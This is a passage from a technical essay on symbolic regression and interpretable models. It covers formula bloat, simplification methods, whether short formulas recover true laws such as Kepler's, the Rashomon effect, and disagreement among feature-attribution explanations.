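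Virgolin and colleagues also blame this growth on the usual methods of recombination, which replace or stack whole blocks of a formula. Several algorithms on SRBench, a large symbolic regression benchmark that their 2022 paper discusses, produce formulas averaging more than 100 components. In the researchers' experience, such formulas are too large to interpret, even if every component is a familiar operation.

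### Two constants that block a simplification

A formula can also be bloated without containing any piece that is obviously useless. For one task in their 2022 competition, de Franca and colleagues generated data from a rational function, which is one polynomial divided by another:

y = (0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1) / (0.2(x₁² + x₂²) + 1)

The best answer came from Operon, a fast genetic programming system that fits a coefficient to every variable. With A standing for 0.2x₁² + 1, and with rounded constants, its formula had this numerator and denominator:

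numerator = −1.66x₁ + (−0.02x₁ − 0.15)(−16.15x₂ − 6.46)

denominator = A × √(0.19x₂²/A + 1) × √(0.21x₂²/A + 1)

Operon's formula has 59 nodes when written out in full, compared with 27 for the true function. The two square roots differ only in the constants 0.19 and 0.21. If both constants were 0.2, the roots would be equal and their product would be 0.2x₂²/A + 1. Multiplying that by A gives 0.2x₁² + 0.2x₂² + 1, which is the true denominator.

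The numerator is also right, apart from rounding. The printed version expands to 0.32x₁x₂ − 1.53x₁ + 2.42x₂ + 0.97. If its 0.02 and 0.15 were rounded from 0.0248 and 0.1548, expanding it with the unrounded values gives almost exactly the true numerator.

Using 0.19 and 0.21 instead of 0.2 changes the denominator by at most 0.13%, whatever the inputs are, so making the constants equal would hardly improve the fit to the data. But a computer algebra program can merge the roots only if they are exactly equal. The competition used such a program to check answers, and de Franca and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed correct formulas for this reason.

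### Size limits and penalties

The simplest remedy is to reject any formula above a maximum size, but the search tends to produce formulas close to that limit. De França and Kronberger set a limit of 50 nodes on twelve data sets, with an adjustment for Operon, which counts size differently. A plain genetic programming system produced formulas averaging 48.8 nodes, and Operon's averaged 48.2. On nine other data sets, the limits were 20 or 30 nodes, averaging 24.4, and every program they tested produced formulas averaging between 19.8 and 23.7 nodes.

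The limit therefore largely determines how long the formulas will be, and people usually set it before they know what length is needed. With a limit of 20 nodes, a search could not return the 27-node rational function unless it found a way to write it in 20 nodes or fewer.

A penalty is more flexible. The program adds a fixed amount per node to the error, as Rudin does with λ, and minimises the total. In the invented example, x·x + 1 has five nodes and an error of 0.01, while the version with the cosine has twelve nodes and almost no error. With a penalty of 0.002 per node, the totals are 0.020 and 0.024, so the program chooses the short formula. With a penalty of 0.001, they are 0.015 and 0.012, so it chooses the version with the cosine. The right penalty depends on how noisy the data are, which the analyst may not know.

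### Searching for accuracy and simplicity together

Two-objective search avoids setting a price in advance. The program treats error and complexity as separate aims and discards a formula only if another is at least as good on both and better on one. The formulas that remain at the end are the Pareto front. Suppose that the search has found these five formulas:

| Formula | Nodes | Error | On the Pareto front? |
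|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1 | 11.96 | Yes |
| x·x | 3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 2x + 1 | 5 | 2.41 | No, x·x is shorter and more accurate |
| x·x + 1 | 5 | 0.01 | Yes |
| x·x + 1 + 0.1cos(3.14x) | 12 | 0.00 | Yes |

Somebody still has to choose one of the four formulas on the front, but can now see how much each extra node reduces the error. Going from three nodes to five removes 99% of the remaining error, and going from five to twelve removes only 0.01, so most people would choose x·x + 1. Real fronts often have no obvious stopping point. It then helps to recalculate the errors on data the search has not used, as Virgolin and colleagues did in 2020, because formulas that fit noise tend to drop off the front.

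The front also depends on how the program measures complexity. Virgolin and colleagues tested the score from their survey instead of size as the second aim. They used five artificial and eight real data sets, with 50 runs on each, and compared formulas at the same relative position on the two fronts. Near the accurate end, the search that used the score found formulas with significantly lower errors on new data for nine data sets, and the other four showed no significant difference.

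The formulas found using the score were often longer than those found by minimising size, so the comparison doesn't show that the score gives better accuracy at the same length. For aircraft wing noise, the typical formula near the accurate end had 13 nodes and an error of 0.519 when the search used the score, compared with 5 nodes and an error of 0.586 when it minimised size. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

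The longer formulas typically contained fewer functions such as sines and logarithms, and fewer of these nested inside one another, which is unsurprising because the score penalises these features most. Virgolin and colleagues judged the most complex ones to be at least as easy to interpret as those from the other search, but they didn't ask anyone else. They suspect that greater diversity among the formulas improved accuracy. Because the score depends on four counts rather than size alone, more formulas can survive side by side, and the search is less likely to get stuck.

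### Methods built for small formulas

Another approach is to change how the search makes new formulas. GP-GOMEA looks for patterns of components that occur together in good formulas and keeps them intact during recombination. Virgolin and colleagues, who helped develop it, report that it achieved some of the best trade-offs between accuracy and size on SRBench. Better recombination matters most for short formulas, where replacing one large branch can change nearly the whole formula.

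In *GESR* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two small language models make choices that are normally random. One proposes the new symbol in a mutation, and the other picks the branches to swap in a crossover. The researchers trained both models on changes that had improved a formula's fit. Based on the results for each of 13 groups of benchmark problems, formulas averaged 38.6 nodes without this guidance and about 19 with it. (The 22.0 in the paper's summary is the average for guided mutation alone.) The search also took a third less time.

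Guidance raised accuracy on the twelve groups of problems with known formulas. On the real data sets, it cut the average size from 41.6 nodes to 23.7 but lowered R² from 0.952 to 0.936. R² may have fallen because real data need not follow any short formula, so some of the extra nodes improved the fit. Li and colleagues also note that the method stops working when the data have more input variables than the data used to train the models.

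A stricter approach restricts the form of the formula. Interaction-transformation models, for example, are weighted sums of terms, and each term applies one function to a product of powers of the variables, as in 2sin(x₁²x₂) + 3√x₃. No function can sit inside another, which avoids the feature that the survey score penalises most. The program can also calculate the best weights directly instead of searching for them. But many functions can't be written exactly in this form, including the rational function from the competition. A later variant allows rational functions like this one by dividing one sum by another, but its formulas are less simple.

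Restrictions help most when the true formula fits them. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 methods on 24 data sets, including several behind well-known scientific laws. Only the interaction-transformation method recovered one of these laws, a relation between the brightness of certain stars and how fast they pulsate. That law is a single logarithm with a coefficient.

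### Simplification

One can also let formulas grow and simplify them afterwards, but ordinary algebra software is not very good at this. It applies one rule at a time and discards the earlier versions, so an unlucky order of rules can leave it unable to simplify the formula further. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues did little simplification before counting nodes because SymPy, a common algebra program, can make formulas longer. Virgolin and colleagues tried using SymPy during the search, which made the search far slower.

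An equality graph keeps every version of an expression, so the result depends less on the order in which rules are applied. It groups equal expressions, such as 2x and x + x. The program finds which algebraic rules apply anywhere in the graph, adds the resulting expressions, merges groups that turn out to be equal, and repeats. It can then pick the smallest expression in a group. For example, it can reduce log a + log x to log(ax), which has one fewer node.

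The graph also removes surplus constants. If a and b are both adjustable, ax/b describes the same functions as ax, so the program drops b. This makes the formula shorter and the remaining constants easier to fit. A full graph can become exponentially large, so de França and Kronberger apply only one round of rules to each new formula, even though this misses some equalities.

They built such a graph into a genetic programming system called eggp, which also uses it to avoid trying equivalent formulas twice. The table compares eggp's two-objective version with three other programs on two collections of data sets. Accuracy is the average R² on new data, with negative values counted as zero.

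| Program | Nodes, 12 benchmark sets | Accuracy | Nodes, 9 real-world sets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eggp | 28.1 | 0.56 | 23.3 | 0.86 |
| PySR | 38.4 | 0.53 | 19.8 | 0.67 |
| Operon | 48.2 | 0.50 | 22.8 | 0.85 |
| Plain genetic programming | 48.8 | 0.46 | 23.7 | 0.79 |

On the benchmark sets, eggp's formulas were much shorter than Operon's and at least as accurate on average. On the real-world sets, where the size limits were lower, its formulas were no shorter. The equality graph may not be the only reason for the shorter formulas on the benchmark sets. Eggp fitted its constants on two thirds of the training data and evaluated formulas on the remaining third, which discourages fitting noise and could by itself lead to shorter formulas. Eggp was 5 to 15 times slower than Operon, but so was the plain system written with the same software, so the graph added little time.

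An equality graph would not simplify Operon's competition formula, because no algebraic rule makes 0.19 equal to 0.21. For such cases, Aldeia developed a method that groups branches by their outputs on the data and replaces a long branch with a shorter one that gives nearly the same values. It could in principle replace the product of the two square roots with 0.2x₂²/A + 1, if the search had already produced that expression. The risk is that branches with similar outputs on the available data can differ on other data.

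### Asking people during the search

The second objective can be an estimate from a small neural network instead of a fixed measure of complexity. The network learns during the search from the user's comparisons of formulas. Virgolin, Nadizar and their colleagues used this approach in their two studies with students.

Students in the later study preferred standard formulas on average, but according to Nadizar and colleagues, those in the 2021 study tended to prefer the personalised ones. Participants in the 2021 study each gave about 100 answers, twice as many as those in the later study. The 2021 network also received a simpler description of each formula, so it had less to learn.

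The method needs so many answers that the user has to respond to questions throughout a ten-minute search, which is a lot of work for a single formula. The method makes more sense for someone who will need many formulas, such as an engineer who models a new machine every week. The user needn't answer at a constant rate, since in simulations it made no significant difference whether the answers came mainly in the first or the second half of the search.

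### Formulas for emergency patients

*Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (Aldeia, Romano and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these remedies in a program called Brush. Brush uses two-objective search, limits formulas to 100 nodes, includes a mutation that can delete nodes, and applies Aldeia's simplification at the end. It also allows "if … then … else" anywhere in a formula, because hospital scores usually consist of thresholds.

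The researchers tested whether Brush could recover known rules in a compact form, using records of 10,000 emergency patients with 77 variables each. The targets were quantities that doctors already calculate, rather than patient outcomes. One was mean arterial pressure, which is a third of the systolic blood pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic. The others were whether a patient counts as high-risk on two warning scores, CART and a simplified version of MEWS.

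Accuracy in the table is R² for mean arterial pressure and the area under the precision-recall curve for the warning scores. That area is 1 for a perfect ranking of patients and about 0.1 for a random one in these data.

| Target | Method | Accuracy | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | Brush | 1.00 | 13 |
| | Linear model | 1.00 | 303 |
| | Decision tree | 0.81 | 11,662 |
| High risk on CART | Brush | 0.99 | 74 |
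| | Logistic regression | 0.75 | 303 |
| | Decision tree | 0.99 | 38 |
| High risk on MEWS | Brush | 0.95 | 62 |
| | Decision tree | 0.99 | 64 |

Brush did best on mean arterial pressure, which is a simple weighted sum. A decision tree can only approximate a sum in constant steps, so it needed thousands of nodes and was still less accurate. The warning scores are made of thresholds, which suit a decision tree. On the CART score, the tree was as accurate as Brush with about half as many nodes, and on the MEWS score it was more accurate at about the same size. The form that gives the shortest model therefore depends on the rule behind the data.

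The paper prints two of Brush's formulas from preliminary runs. The researchers chose the smallest formulas that were accurate enough by two measures. The one for CART has 62 nodes. It first checks whether the patient breathes at least 21 times a minute and, if so, puts the probability of high risk at 73%. Otherwise it uses blood pressure, heart rate and age.

Aldeia and colleagues write that this resembles a clinician's reasoning and is consistent with the original score, but the first step contains a mistake. CART gives only 8 points for 21 to 23 breaths a minute, and high risk starts at 12. A young patient who breathes 22 times a minute and is otherwise normal is therefore not high-risk on CART, but the formula classifies them as high-risk. Having the formula is an advantage because anyone can compare it with the scoring table and find this error in a minute.

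Other parts are harder to understand. One branch subtracts the patient's heart rate from their age, and another subtracts their blood pressure from 1. These quantities have no medical meaning, so the formula fails Lipton's test of decomposability. The last branch uses oxygen saturation, which isn't part of CART. The researchers call the models simple and interpretable, but they didn't report showing them to doctors or nurses, who can already calculate CART by adding four numbers from a table.

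### What simplicity costs in accuracy

Removing code that has no effect leaves accuracy unchanged, and removing code that fits noise can improve accuracy on new data. Accuracy falls when a formula loses parts that describe something real, and how far a formula can be simplified before that happens depends on the data.

In the benchmark of 25 methods, Aldeia and colleagues ran each method 30 times on every data set. No method was best on all of them, and the most accurate formula was often not the shortest. On a data set about sleep apnoea, for example, FFX was the most accurate method, while Rils-Rols was slightly less accurate but produced a smaller formula. For twelve data sets from the sciences, the researchers compared the results with the accepted formulas. The methods found longer formulas that fitted better or shorter ones that fitted worse, but hardly ever one that was both shorter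 and a better fit.

Newer results on length and accuracy are also mixed. On the twelve benchmark sets in the comparison of eggp with other programs, the shortest formulas were the most accurate on average. On the nine real-world sets, PySR's formulas were the shortest and the least accurate. Different programs search in different ways, so neither result isolates the effect of length. The guided and unguided searches are easier to compare in Li and colleagues' experiment, where halving the length lowered R² by about 0.015 on real data.

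The measured cost can also be an artefact of how a program measures simplicity. Nadizar and colleagues list formulas for house prices in Boston from a search that had a simulated reader with a separate dislike for each symbol at each position. These three come from different points on the Pareto front:

| Position on the front | Formula | R² on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Near the accurate end | x₁₂ − x₃ − x₁₂ − max(x₁₂, x₅) | 0.78 |
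| Middle | x₁₂ − max(x₁₂ − max(x₆, x₅), x₅) | 0.68 |
| Near the simple end | x₁₁ − x₁₁ + x₅ − x₈ − x₀ | 0.29 |

Once simplified, the first formula is hardly longer than the last, and its R² is 0.49 higher. In the first, x₁₂ cancels, which leaves −x₃ − max(x₁₂, x₅), and in the last, x₁₁ cancels, which leaves x₅ − x₈ − x₀. The middle formula, with one maximum inside another, is arguably the hardest to follow. Someone who chose from this front without simplifying the formulas first could give up a lot of accuracy for almost no gain in simplicity.

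### Shorter formulas and better understanding

There is good evidence that these methods shorten formulas, but much less that they help people. Most of the experiments counted nodes or relied on the researchers' own judgement, and the studies with students recorded only preferences. In 2022, Virgolin and colleagues called for user studies to check whether an objective such as small size has the desired effect in practice. They added that in their clinical work they had needed several sessions with users to find out what they wanted.

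There is still good reason to expect shorter formulas to help readers somewhat. In the apartment experiments, people guessed the model's predictions better when they saw two coefficients rather than eight, and few people would rather read Operon's 59-node formula than the 27-node true function. But the shortest version of a formula isn't always the clearest. The polynomial 0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1 has 15 nodes, and its factored form has 11. The centred form, which shows the output of a typical case and the effect of each variable near it, has 23. A program that minimises size would therefore discard the version that is probably most useful to readers.

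Equality graphs make this easy to fix in principle, because they store many versions of a formula and the program can choose among them by any rule, such as the survey score or a preference for centred variables. Researchers could also use these versions in an experiment, showing different ones to different people and asking how the output changes when an input rises. Every version would make the same predictions, so any difference in the answers would come from how the formula is written.

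## Does a short and accurate formula describe how the data arose?

A short, accurate and readable formula can still misdescribe how the data arose. Someone who understands it knows how the model behaves, but may draw false conclusions about the planets or patients it is meant to describe. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, distinguishes a fitting function, which only has to summarise a pattern in the data, from the law behind the pattern. Symbolic regression can return either, and a reader usually can't tell which from the formula alone.

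### Kepler's planets

Kepler's third law relates the time P that a planet takes to orbit the Sun to its average distance a from the Sun. The square of P is proportional to the cube of a, so P is proportional to a^1.5. Doubling the distance multiplies P by about 2.8, whatever the starting distance.

The benchmark of 25 methods by Aldeia and colleagues included Kepler's own data. For each scientific data set, they printed the formula that came closest to the accepted law in size and accuracy. For the planets, it was:

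P = 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

This formula has ten nodes and an R² of 1.00. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Aldeia and colleagues standardised the data, so a and P are measured in standard deviations above or below the average.

The output can never exceed 1.98 + 0.78 = 2.76, so anyone who treated the formula as a law would conclude that there is a limit to how long an orbit can take. With modern figures for the six planets Kepler knew, that limit is about 40 years, give or take a few depending on which planets set the scale, but Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the Sun and Neptune takes 165.

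This mistake was hard to avoid with these data. There are only six rows, and the benchmark set aside a quarter of each data set for testing, which left four or five planets for fitting a formula with four constants. The R² of 1.00 therefore rests on one or two planets. Between Mercury and Saturn, most of the formula's curve bends upwards, as a^1.5 does, so it is hard to tell apart from a^1.5.

Standardising also made the law harder to find. In the original units, a^1.5 has three nodes. When the data are standardised using all six planets, the same law becomes 0.57(a + 0.93)^1.5 − 0.71, which has nine, so a preference for short formulas hardly favours it over the tanh formula. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, Cranmer (2023) fitted formulas to all six planets in the original units and searched each program's whole Pareto front for the law.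 Cranmer's own program, PySR, found it in all five runs, and a program called DSR found it in four. The other four programs never found it, although Operon's formula differed from it only by a constant factor each time.

Even when a program finds the law, it may find rivals too. *AI Descartes* (2021) lists the formulas that several programs returned for the planets, including these two, where d is the distance:

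0.3652 d√d

8.455 d sin(√d / e^π)

The first formula is Kepler's law, with distances in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun and periods in thousands of days. The second agrees with it to within 1% as far out as Neptune, because the sine of a small number is nearly the number itself. But it gives a period of zero at about 5,300 times the Earth's distance. AI Descartes therefore uses background theory as well as data to choose between candidate formulas.

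### How often programs recover the true formula

Two of the twelve scientific data sets in the benchmark have no known true equation. The 25 methods recovered the law behind one of the other ten, Leavitt's law about pulsating stars. The table shows two of the failures and one law that was nearly recovered.

| Data | Formula found | R² | Accepted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets (Kepler) | 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78 | 1.00 | P ∝ a^1.5 |
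| Light from hydrogen (Rydberg) | 1.01 exp(0.1 exp(1.73n₁ − 1.31n₂)) − exp(−0.69n₁) | 1.00 | 1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²) |
| Receding galaxies (Hubble) | D + 0.090 | 0.86 | v = H₀D |

Of the three formulas, the one that fits Hubble's data least accurately is the only one close to the true law. The measurements were noisy, so even the true law can't fit them perfectly. Aldeia and colleagues warn that a longer formula with a higher R² on such data often fits the noise.

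Larger tests with known formulas also show that accuracy can be a poor guide to how often a method recovers the correct formula. *Dimension Reduction for Symbolic Regression* (Kahlmeyer, Fischer and Giesen, 2025) tested methods on about a hundred equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. PySR and a neural network trained to write formulas had the same average error on new data, but PySR recovered 51% of the equations and the network 1%. Operon had the lowest error but recovered 41%.

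Programs recovered larger formulas less often. None of the four programs tested on a larger collection could recover a 13-node equation for how far a liquid seeps into a narrow pore. Every program recovered more formulas when a preliminary search replaced variables that occur only in a fixed combination, such as r cos φ, with a single variable.

Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, rebuilt symbolic regression tests with realistic ranges for each physical quantity. On the 30 easiest problems, uDSR, which combines neural networks with genetic programming, reached an R² above 0.999 every time but recovered only half of the formulas. On the 40 problems of medium difficulty, it reached that R² 75% of the time and recovered 17.5% of the formulas.

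Sometimes a short formula does show where the data came from. Desmond describes a test with 100,000 noise-free points from an unknown function of one variable. A program that tries every formula up to a certain size found a sharp drop in error at seven nodes, with this result:

y = 0.3989 × 0.6065^(x²)

The constants are very nearly 1/√(2π) and 1/√e, which makes this the standard bell curve. With the exact constants, the error is zero to machine precision. Of the five other programs in the test, only Operon found the bell curve, in a longer form. Recognisable constants and a sudden drop in error are good evidence for a law, but noisy data rarely provide either.

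### Irrelevant variables in short formulas

A formula can also contain the wrong variables. De Franca and colleagues tested for this in their 2022 competition. Programs worked on data that their makers had never seen and had an hour for each small data set. On artificial data, they had to recover an exact formula, pick out the relevant variables, avoid noisy shortcuts, predict beyond the range of the data, and cope with noise. The organisers ranked the programs on accuracy, simplicity and success at the particular task, then combined the ranks with a harmonic mean, so a bad rank in any one of them counted heavily against a program.

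For the task of picking out variables, they generated twenty, of which only the odd-numbered ones affected the target:

y = 0.11x₁³ + 0.91x₃x₅ + 0.68x₇x₉ + 0.26x₁₁²x₁₃ + 0.16x₁₅x₁₇x₁₉

The best-ranked formula came from PySR and was the same at all three noise levels:

y = 7.1x₁ + x₂x₃ + 0.27x₆²x₇

PySR's formula is much easier to read than the true one. But it includes x₂ and x₆, which the organisers point out are irrelevant, and it omits seven of the ten relevant variables. Someone who relied on the formula might work hard to change x₆ without affecting the outcome.

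The variables in the published formula may be mislabeled, though. Among the relevant variables, the second and third are x₃ and x₅, and the sixth and seventh are x₁₁ and x₁₃. With those labels, the formula becomes 7.1x₁ + x₃x₅ + 0.27x₁₁²x₁₃. Its last two terms then almost match two terms of the true function, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the labels were mixed up, PySR used no irrelevant variables, but it still missed half of the relevant ones and replaced a cubic term with a linear one.

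The task with noisy shortcuts gives a more certain example. The data contained the five real variables and noisy copies of the terms in the true function. At the hardest level, the best-ranked formula used three of these copies, including x₆, the copy of 0.77x₁x₂. Writing x₆ instead of 0.77x₁x₂ makes the formula shorter, but a reader would take x₆ for a cause when it is only a rough measurement of x₁ and x₂ combined.

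Matsubara and colleagues added one to three meaningless variables to each of their 120 problems. About 45% of DSR's formulas with an R² above 0.999 then contained at least one of them. One problem was the force of friction, which is the coefficient of friction x₀ times the normal force x₁. With a meaningless x₂ in the data, DSR returned:

x₀x₁ · exp(−x₂² / (x₁ + x₂)) · cos(x₀x₂)

If x₂ is very small, both extra factors are almost exactly 1, so an accuracy test won't detect them. None of PySR's highly accurate formulas contained a meaningless variable, but PySR found far fewer highly accurate formulas than DSR did.

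### Many equally good models

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He imagined two statisticians whose models both pass the usual tests but imply different accounts of how nature produced the data. The Rashomon set for a dataset contains every model of a given kind whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best.

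Rudin uses the same fact to argue for interpretable models. If many different models are accurate, at least one of them is probably simple. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument more precise. If every complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it, then complex models that are at least 2δ apart have different simple neighbours. These neighbours are in the Rashomon set if everything within δ of the complex models is in it. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as the number of complex models one can choose from it that meet both conditions.

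The argument depends on simple models performing nearly as well as complex ones, and on a large Rashomon set. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains that noise tends to make the set large. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The effect may be weaker for problems with little noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, admit that it is generally hard to prove that the Rashomon set for a particular dataset contains an interpretable model.

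A large Rashomon set therefore helps people who want a simple model, but makes it harder to infer a mechanism from that model. If twenty simple formulas fit equally well and imply different mechanisms, at least nineteen are wrong about the mechanism. Rudin noted in 2018 that a small change to the data or the algorithm may produce a completely different model that is just as accurate.

In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) tried 5.2 million formulas on real data about how fast the universe expanded at different times. Judged by description length, about 40 summarised the data more economically than the Friedmann equation, which is part of the standard theory. The researchers concluded that these data don't single out the standard theory's account of the expansion, which doesn't mean the account is wrong.

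A narrow range of data makes the problem worse. Matsubara and colleagues point out that such data can't distinguish Einstein's rule for converting between moving observers from Galileo's older one. In the competition's extrapolation task, programs received data on a function for x between −15 and 15 and had to predict it up to 40. Most did badly, often with a negative R², which means their predictions were worse than always predicting the average. De Franca and colleagues say one can't expect a program to choose correctly among formulas that agree over the range of the data unless it has other information.

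Rudin also separates interpretability from causation. A model may predict new crimes from past ones, but the past crimes don't cause the new ones. For questions about causes, Rudin recommends methods that don't rely on interpreting a single model. One measures how important a variable is across many good models fitted to resamples of the data. Another compares cases that are almost identical except in the variable of interest.

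### An expert judges COVID-19 forecasts

With real data, there is often no true equation to compare a formula with. The last part of the competition by de Franca and colleagues therefore relied on their infectious-disease expert, one of the paper's co-authors. The programs had to predict the next day's COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths in New York State from August 2020 to April 2022. They could use recent counts, running totals, vaccinations, mask rules and school closures.

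The final score was the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and the expert's trust rating from 1 to 5. uDSR won with 5.75, ahead of QLattice with 5.21, and the lowest of the eight programs scored 2.72. According to the organisers, uDSR produced a fairly simple and plausible linear model with one interaction, and it predicted well.

This is weak evidence about how epidemics work. The organisers smoothed the daily counts, so a formula could do well by predicting that tomorrow would resemble the last few days. They trained the programs on five weeks at a time and tested them on the next three, so most test periods lay between two training periods and the formulas seldom had to extrapolate. From each program's ten runs, they showed the expert only the formula that did best on the test data.

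The organisers found that comparing the formulas was hard even for an expert, who first had to decide what counted as interpretable. She rated the formulas one at a time, which the organisers admit may have distorted the results. Comparing every pair of eight formulas would take 28 judgements for each of the three targets. The later journal version, *SRBench++* (De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2025), concludes that a formula's size is only one of many factors experts use to judge interpretability.

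### Judging formulas against the true equation

Matsubara and colleagues recruited 23 people who had doctorates or were studying for them, in fields from physics to nutrition. For 24 physics problems, they saw the true equation next to a formula that a program had found and rated how similar the two were, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (equivalent).

The researchers compared these ratings with R² and with edit distance, the smallest number of nodes one must insert, delete or rename to turn one expression tree into the other. They divided edit distance by the number of nodes in the true equation, capped it at 1, and ignored the values of constants. The ratings had a correlation of −0.42 with edit distance, so formulas closer to the true equation tended to get higher ratings. Their correlation with R² was only 0.005.

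The judges clearly didn't rate formulas by accuracy, but they were asked how much each formula differed from the true equation, which is almost exactly what edit distance measures. The researchers had also picked many of the formulas because they had the highest R² for their problem, so their R² values probably varied little, which would weaken any correlation with the ratings. A correlation of −0.42 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the ratings.

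A small edit distance doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. If C stands for any constant, the tanh formula for the planets is C·tanh(C·a + C) + C. Deleting the tanh, changing the plus inside the brackets to a power, and changing the multiplication there to a plus gives C·(C + a)^C + C, which is the form of Kepler's law in standardised units. Three edits divided by nine nodes gives a distance of 0.33, but only the Kepler formula can produce an orbital period of 165 years. Edit distance also requires the true equation, so a scientist looking for an unknown law can't use it.

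### Inspecting a wrong formula and rejecting it

Supporters of readable formulas can argue that a wrong one does less harm because a reader can inspect and reject it. This works when the reader knows something that the formula contradicts. The power engineers in New York could read Rudin's logistic models of manhole fires, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. A physicist would reject DSR's formula for friction because of the cosine. The researchers in the apartment experiments also spotted the absurd value of extra bathrooms, but seeing the formula did not help their participants correct for it.

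Inspection works less well for the tanh formula. A reader would have to know that tanh levels off, convert 2.76 standard deviations into years, and find a limit of about 40 years implausible. Kepler would have had no observation to test that limit, because the slowest planet he knew was Saturn, which takes 29 years to orbit the Sun. Inspection doesn't help when the variables are x₂ and x₆ and stand for nothing, and it can't settle which of 40 good formulas for the expansion of the universe is true.

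Astronomers accepted a short formula, Bode's law, on similar evidence. It gives a planet's distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for Earth and 2 for Mars. For Uranus it gives 19.6, close to the true distance of 19.2. Although the formula was easy to read, astronomers learned that it was wrong only after they discovered Neptune, for which it gives 38.8 instead of the true 30.1.

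When two rival formulas are readable, it is easier to find where they disagree and test them there. Kepler's law and the tanh formula give nearly the same periods for planets out to Saturn. At the distance of Uranus, which was discovered in 1781, Kepler's law gives a period of 84 years and the tanh formula gives about 40.

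## Is a formula that needs explaining better than an explained black box?

One definite advantage of a formula over an explained black box is that anyone who has the formula can check exactly whether an explanation of it is true. But a formula isn't necessarily easier to understand. When researchers compared the two directly, people did no better with a linear formula or a decision tree than with a black box, and they found the supposedly interpretable models more confusing.

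### Must an explanation be wrong somewhere?

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one could replace the black box. Even an explanation that agrees closely with the black box can misrepresent how it works, a point she makes about ProPublica's approximation of COMPAS. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an approximation that uses race can match most predictions of a model that doesn't. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

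The argument works well against surrogate models, which are supposed to reproduce the black box's outputs, but not against more limited explanations. For example, "If this applicant earned €1,000 more, the predicted risk would fall by two points" can be exactly true of a black box, even though it covers only one applicant and so couldn't replace the model.

Rudin also objects that explanations can leave out too much to make sense. Her example is a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier. For one picture of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

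Feature attributions such as SHAP values have a similar problem, because each number has an exact meaning that readers may not know. This happens even with a fully visible formula, such as 0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1. Suppose the two inputs are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 10, and consider the case x₁ = 8, x₂ = 2.

| Question about x₁ | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the output change as x₁ rises, with x₂ fixed at 2? | Partial derivative | −0.7 |
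| How far is the output from its overall average when x₁ is 8, averaging over x₂? | Partial dependence, centred | +1.5 |
| What is x₁'s share of the gap between this output and the average output? | SHAP | −0.3 |
| What is x₁'s share of the gap between this output and the output when both inputs are 0? | Integrated gradients | −8.8 |

Integrated gradients adds up the derivatives along a straight line from a reference point to the case. All four answers are correct, but one has the opposite sign from the other three, and another is about 30 times as large as the SHAP value.

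### Disagreement between explanations

Attribution methods disagree on black boxes too. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four benchmarks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median correlation between the feature rankings was below 0.5, even for methods widely treated as interchangeable. The paper points out that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. That is a fair defence of the methods, but a rejected loan applicant would still have received different reasons from different software.

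Data preparation can also change an explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept a classifier fixed and replaced exact ages with age bands. Depending on the test, the predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but the SHAP values changed a lot in 45% to 94% of cases without any change of class. LIME's changes were mostly no larger than its own random variation, but that variation was considerable. When Patel repeated the calculation, LIME's results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's. Changing the model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines different kinds of models that make the same predictions but have different SHAP values.

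Measuring faithfulness doesn't settle the matter, because the measures also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses two measures for explanations that pick out a few features as reasons. Sufficiency is how much the model's score falls when only those features are kept, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when those features are removed, and a large fall is good.

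Suppose a lender's model adds 0.6 to an applicant's refusal score if at least one of two credit agencies reports a missed payment, and another 0.3 if the applicant has high debts. An applicant with reports from both agencies and high debts scores 0.9.

| Reason given for the refusal | Fall when only this remains | Fall when this is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment reported by the first agency | 0.3 | 0 |
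| High debts | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The missed payment is the better reason when judged by sufficiency, but the debts are better when judged by comprehensiveness. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, so someone has to choose between the measures. Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring explanations to be faithful doesn't settle this choice, which must also depend on the explanation's purpose. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs comprehensiveness here, because correcting one agency's report would leave the score at 0.9.

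### Rankings of correlated features

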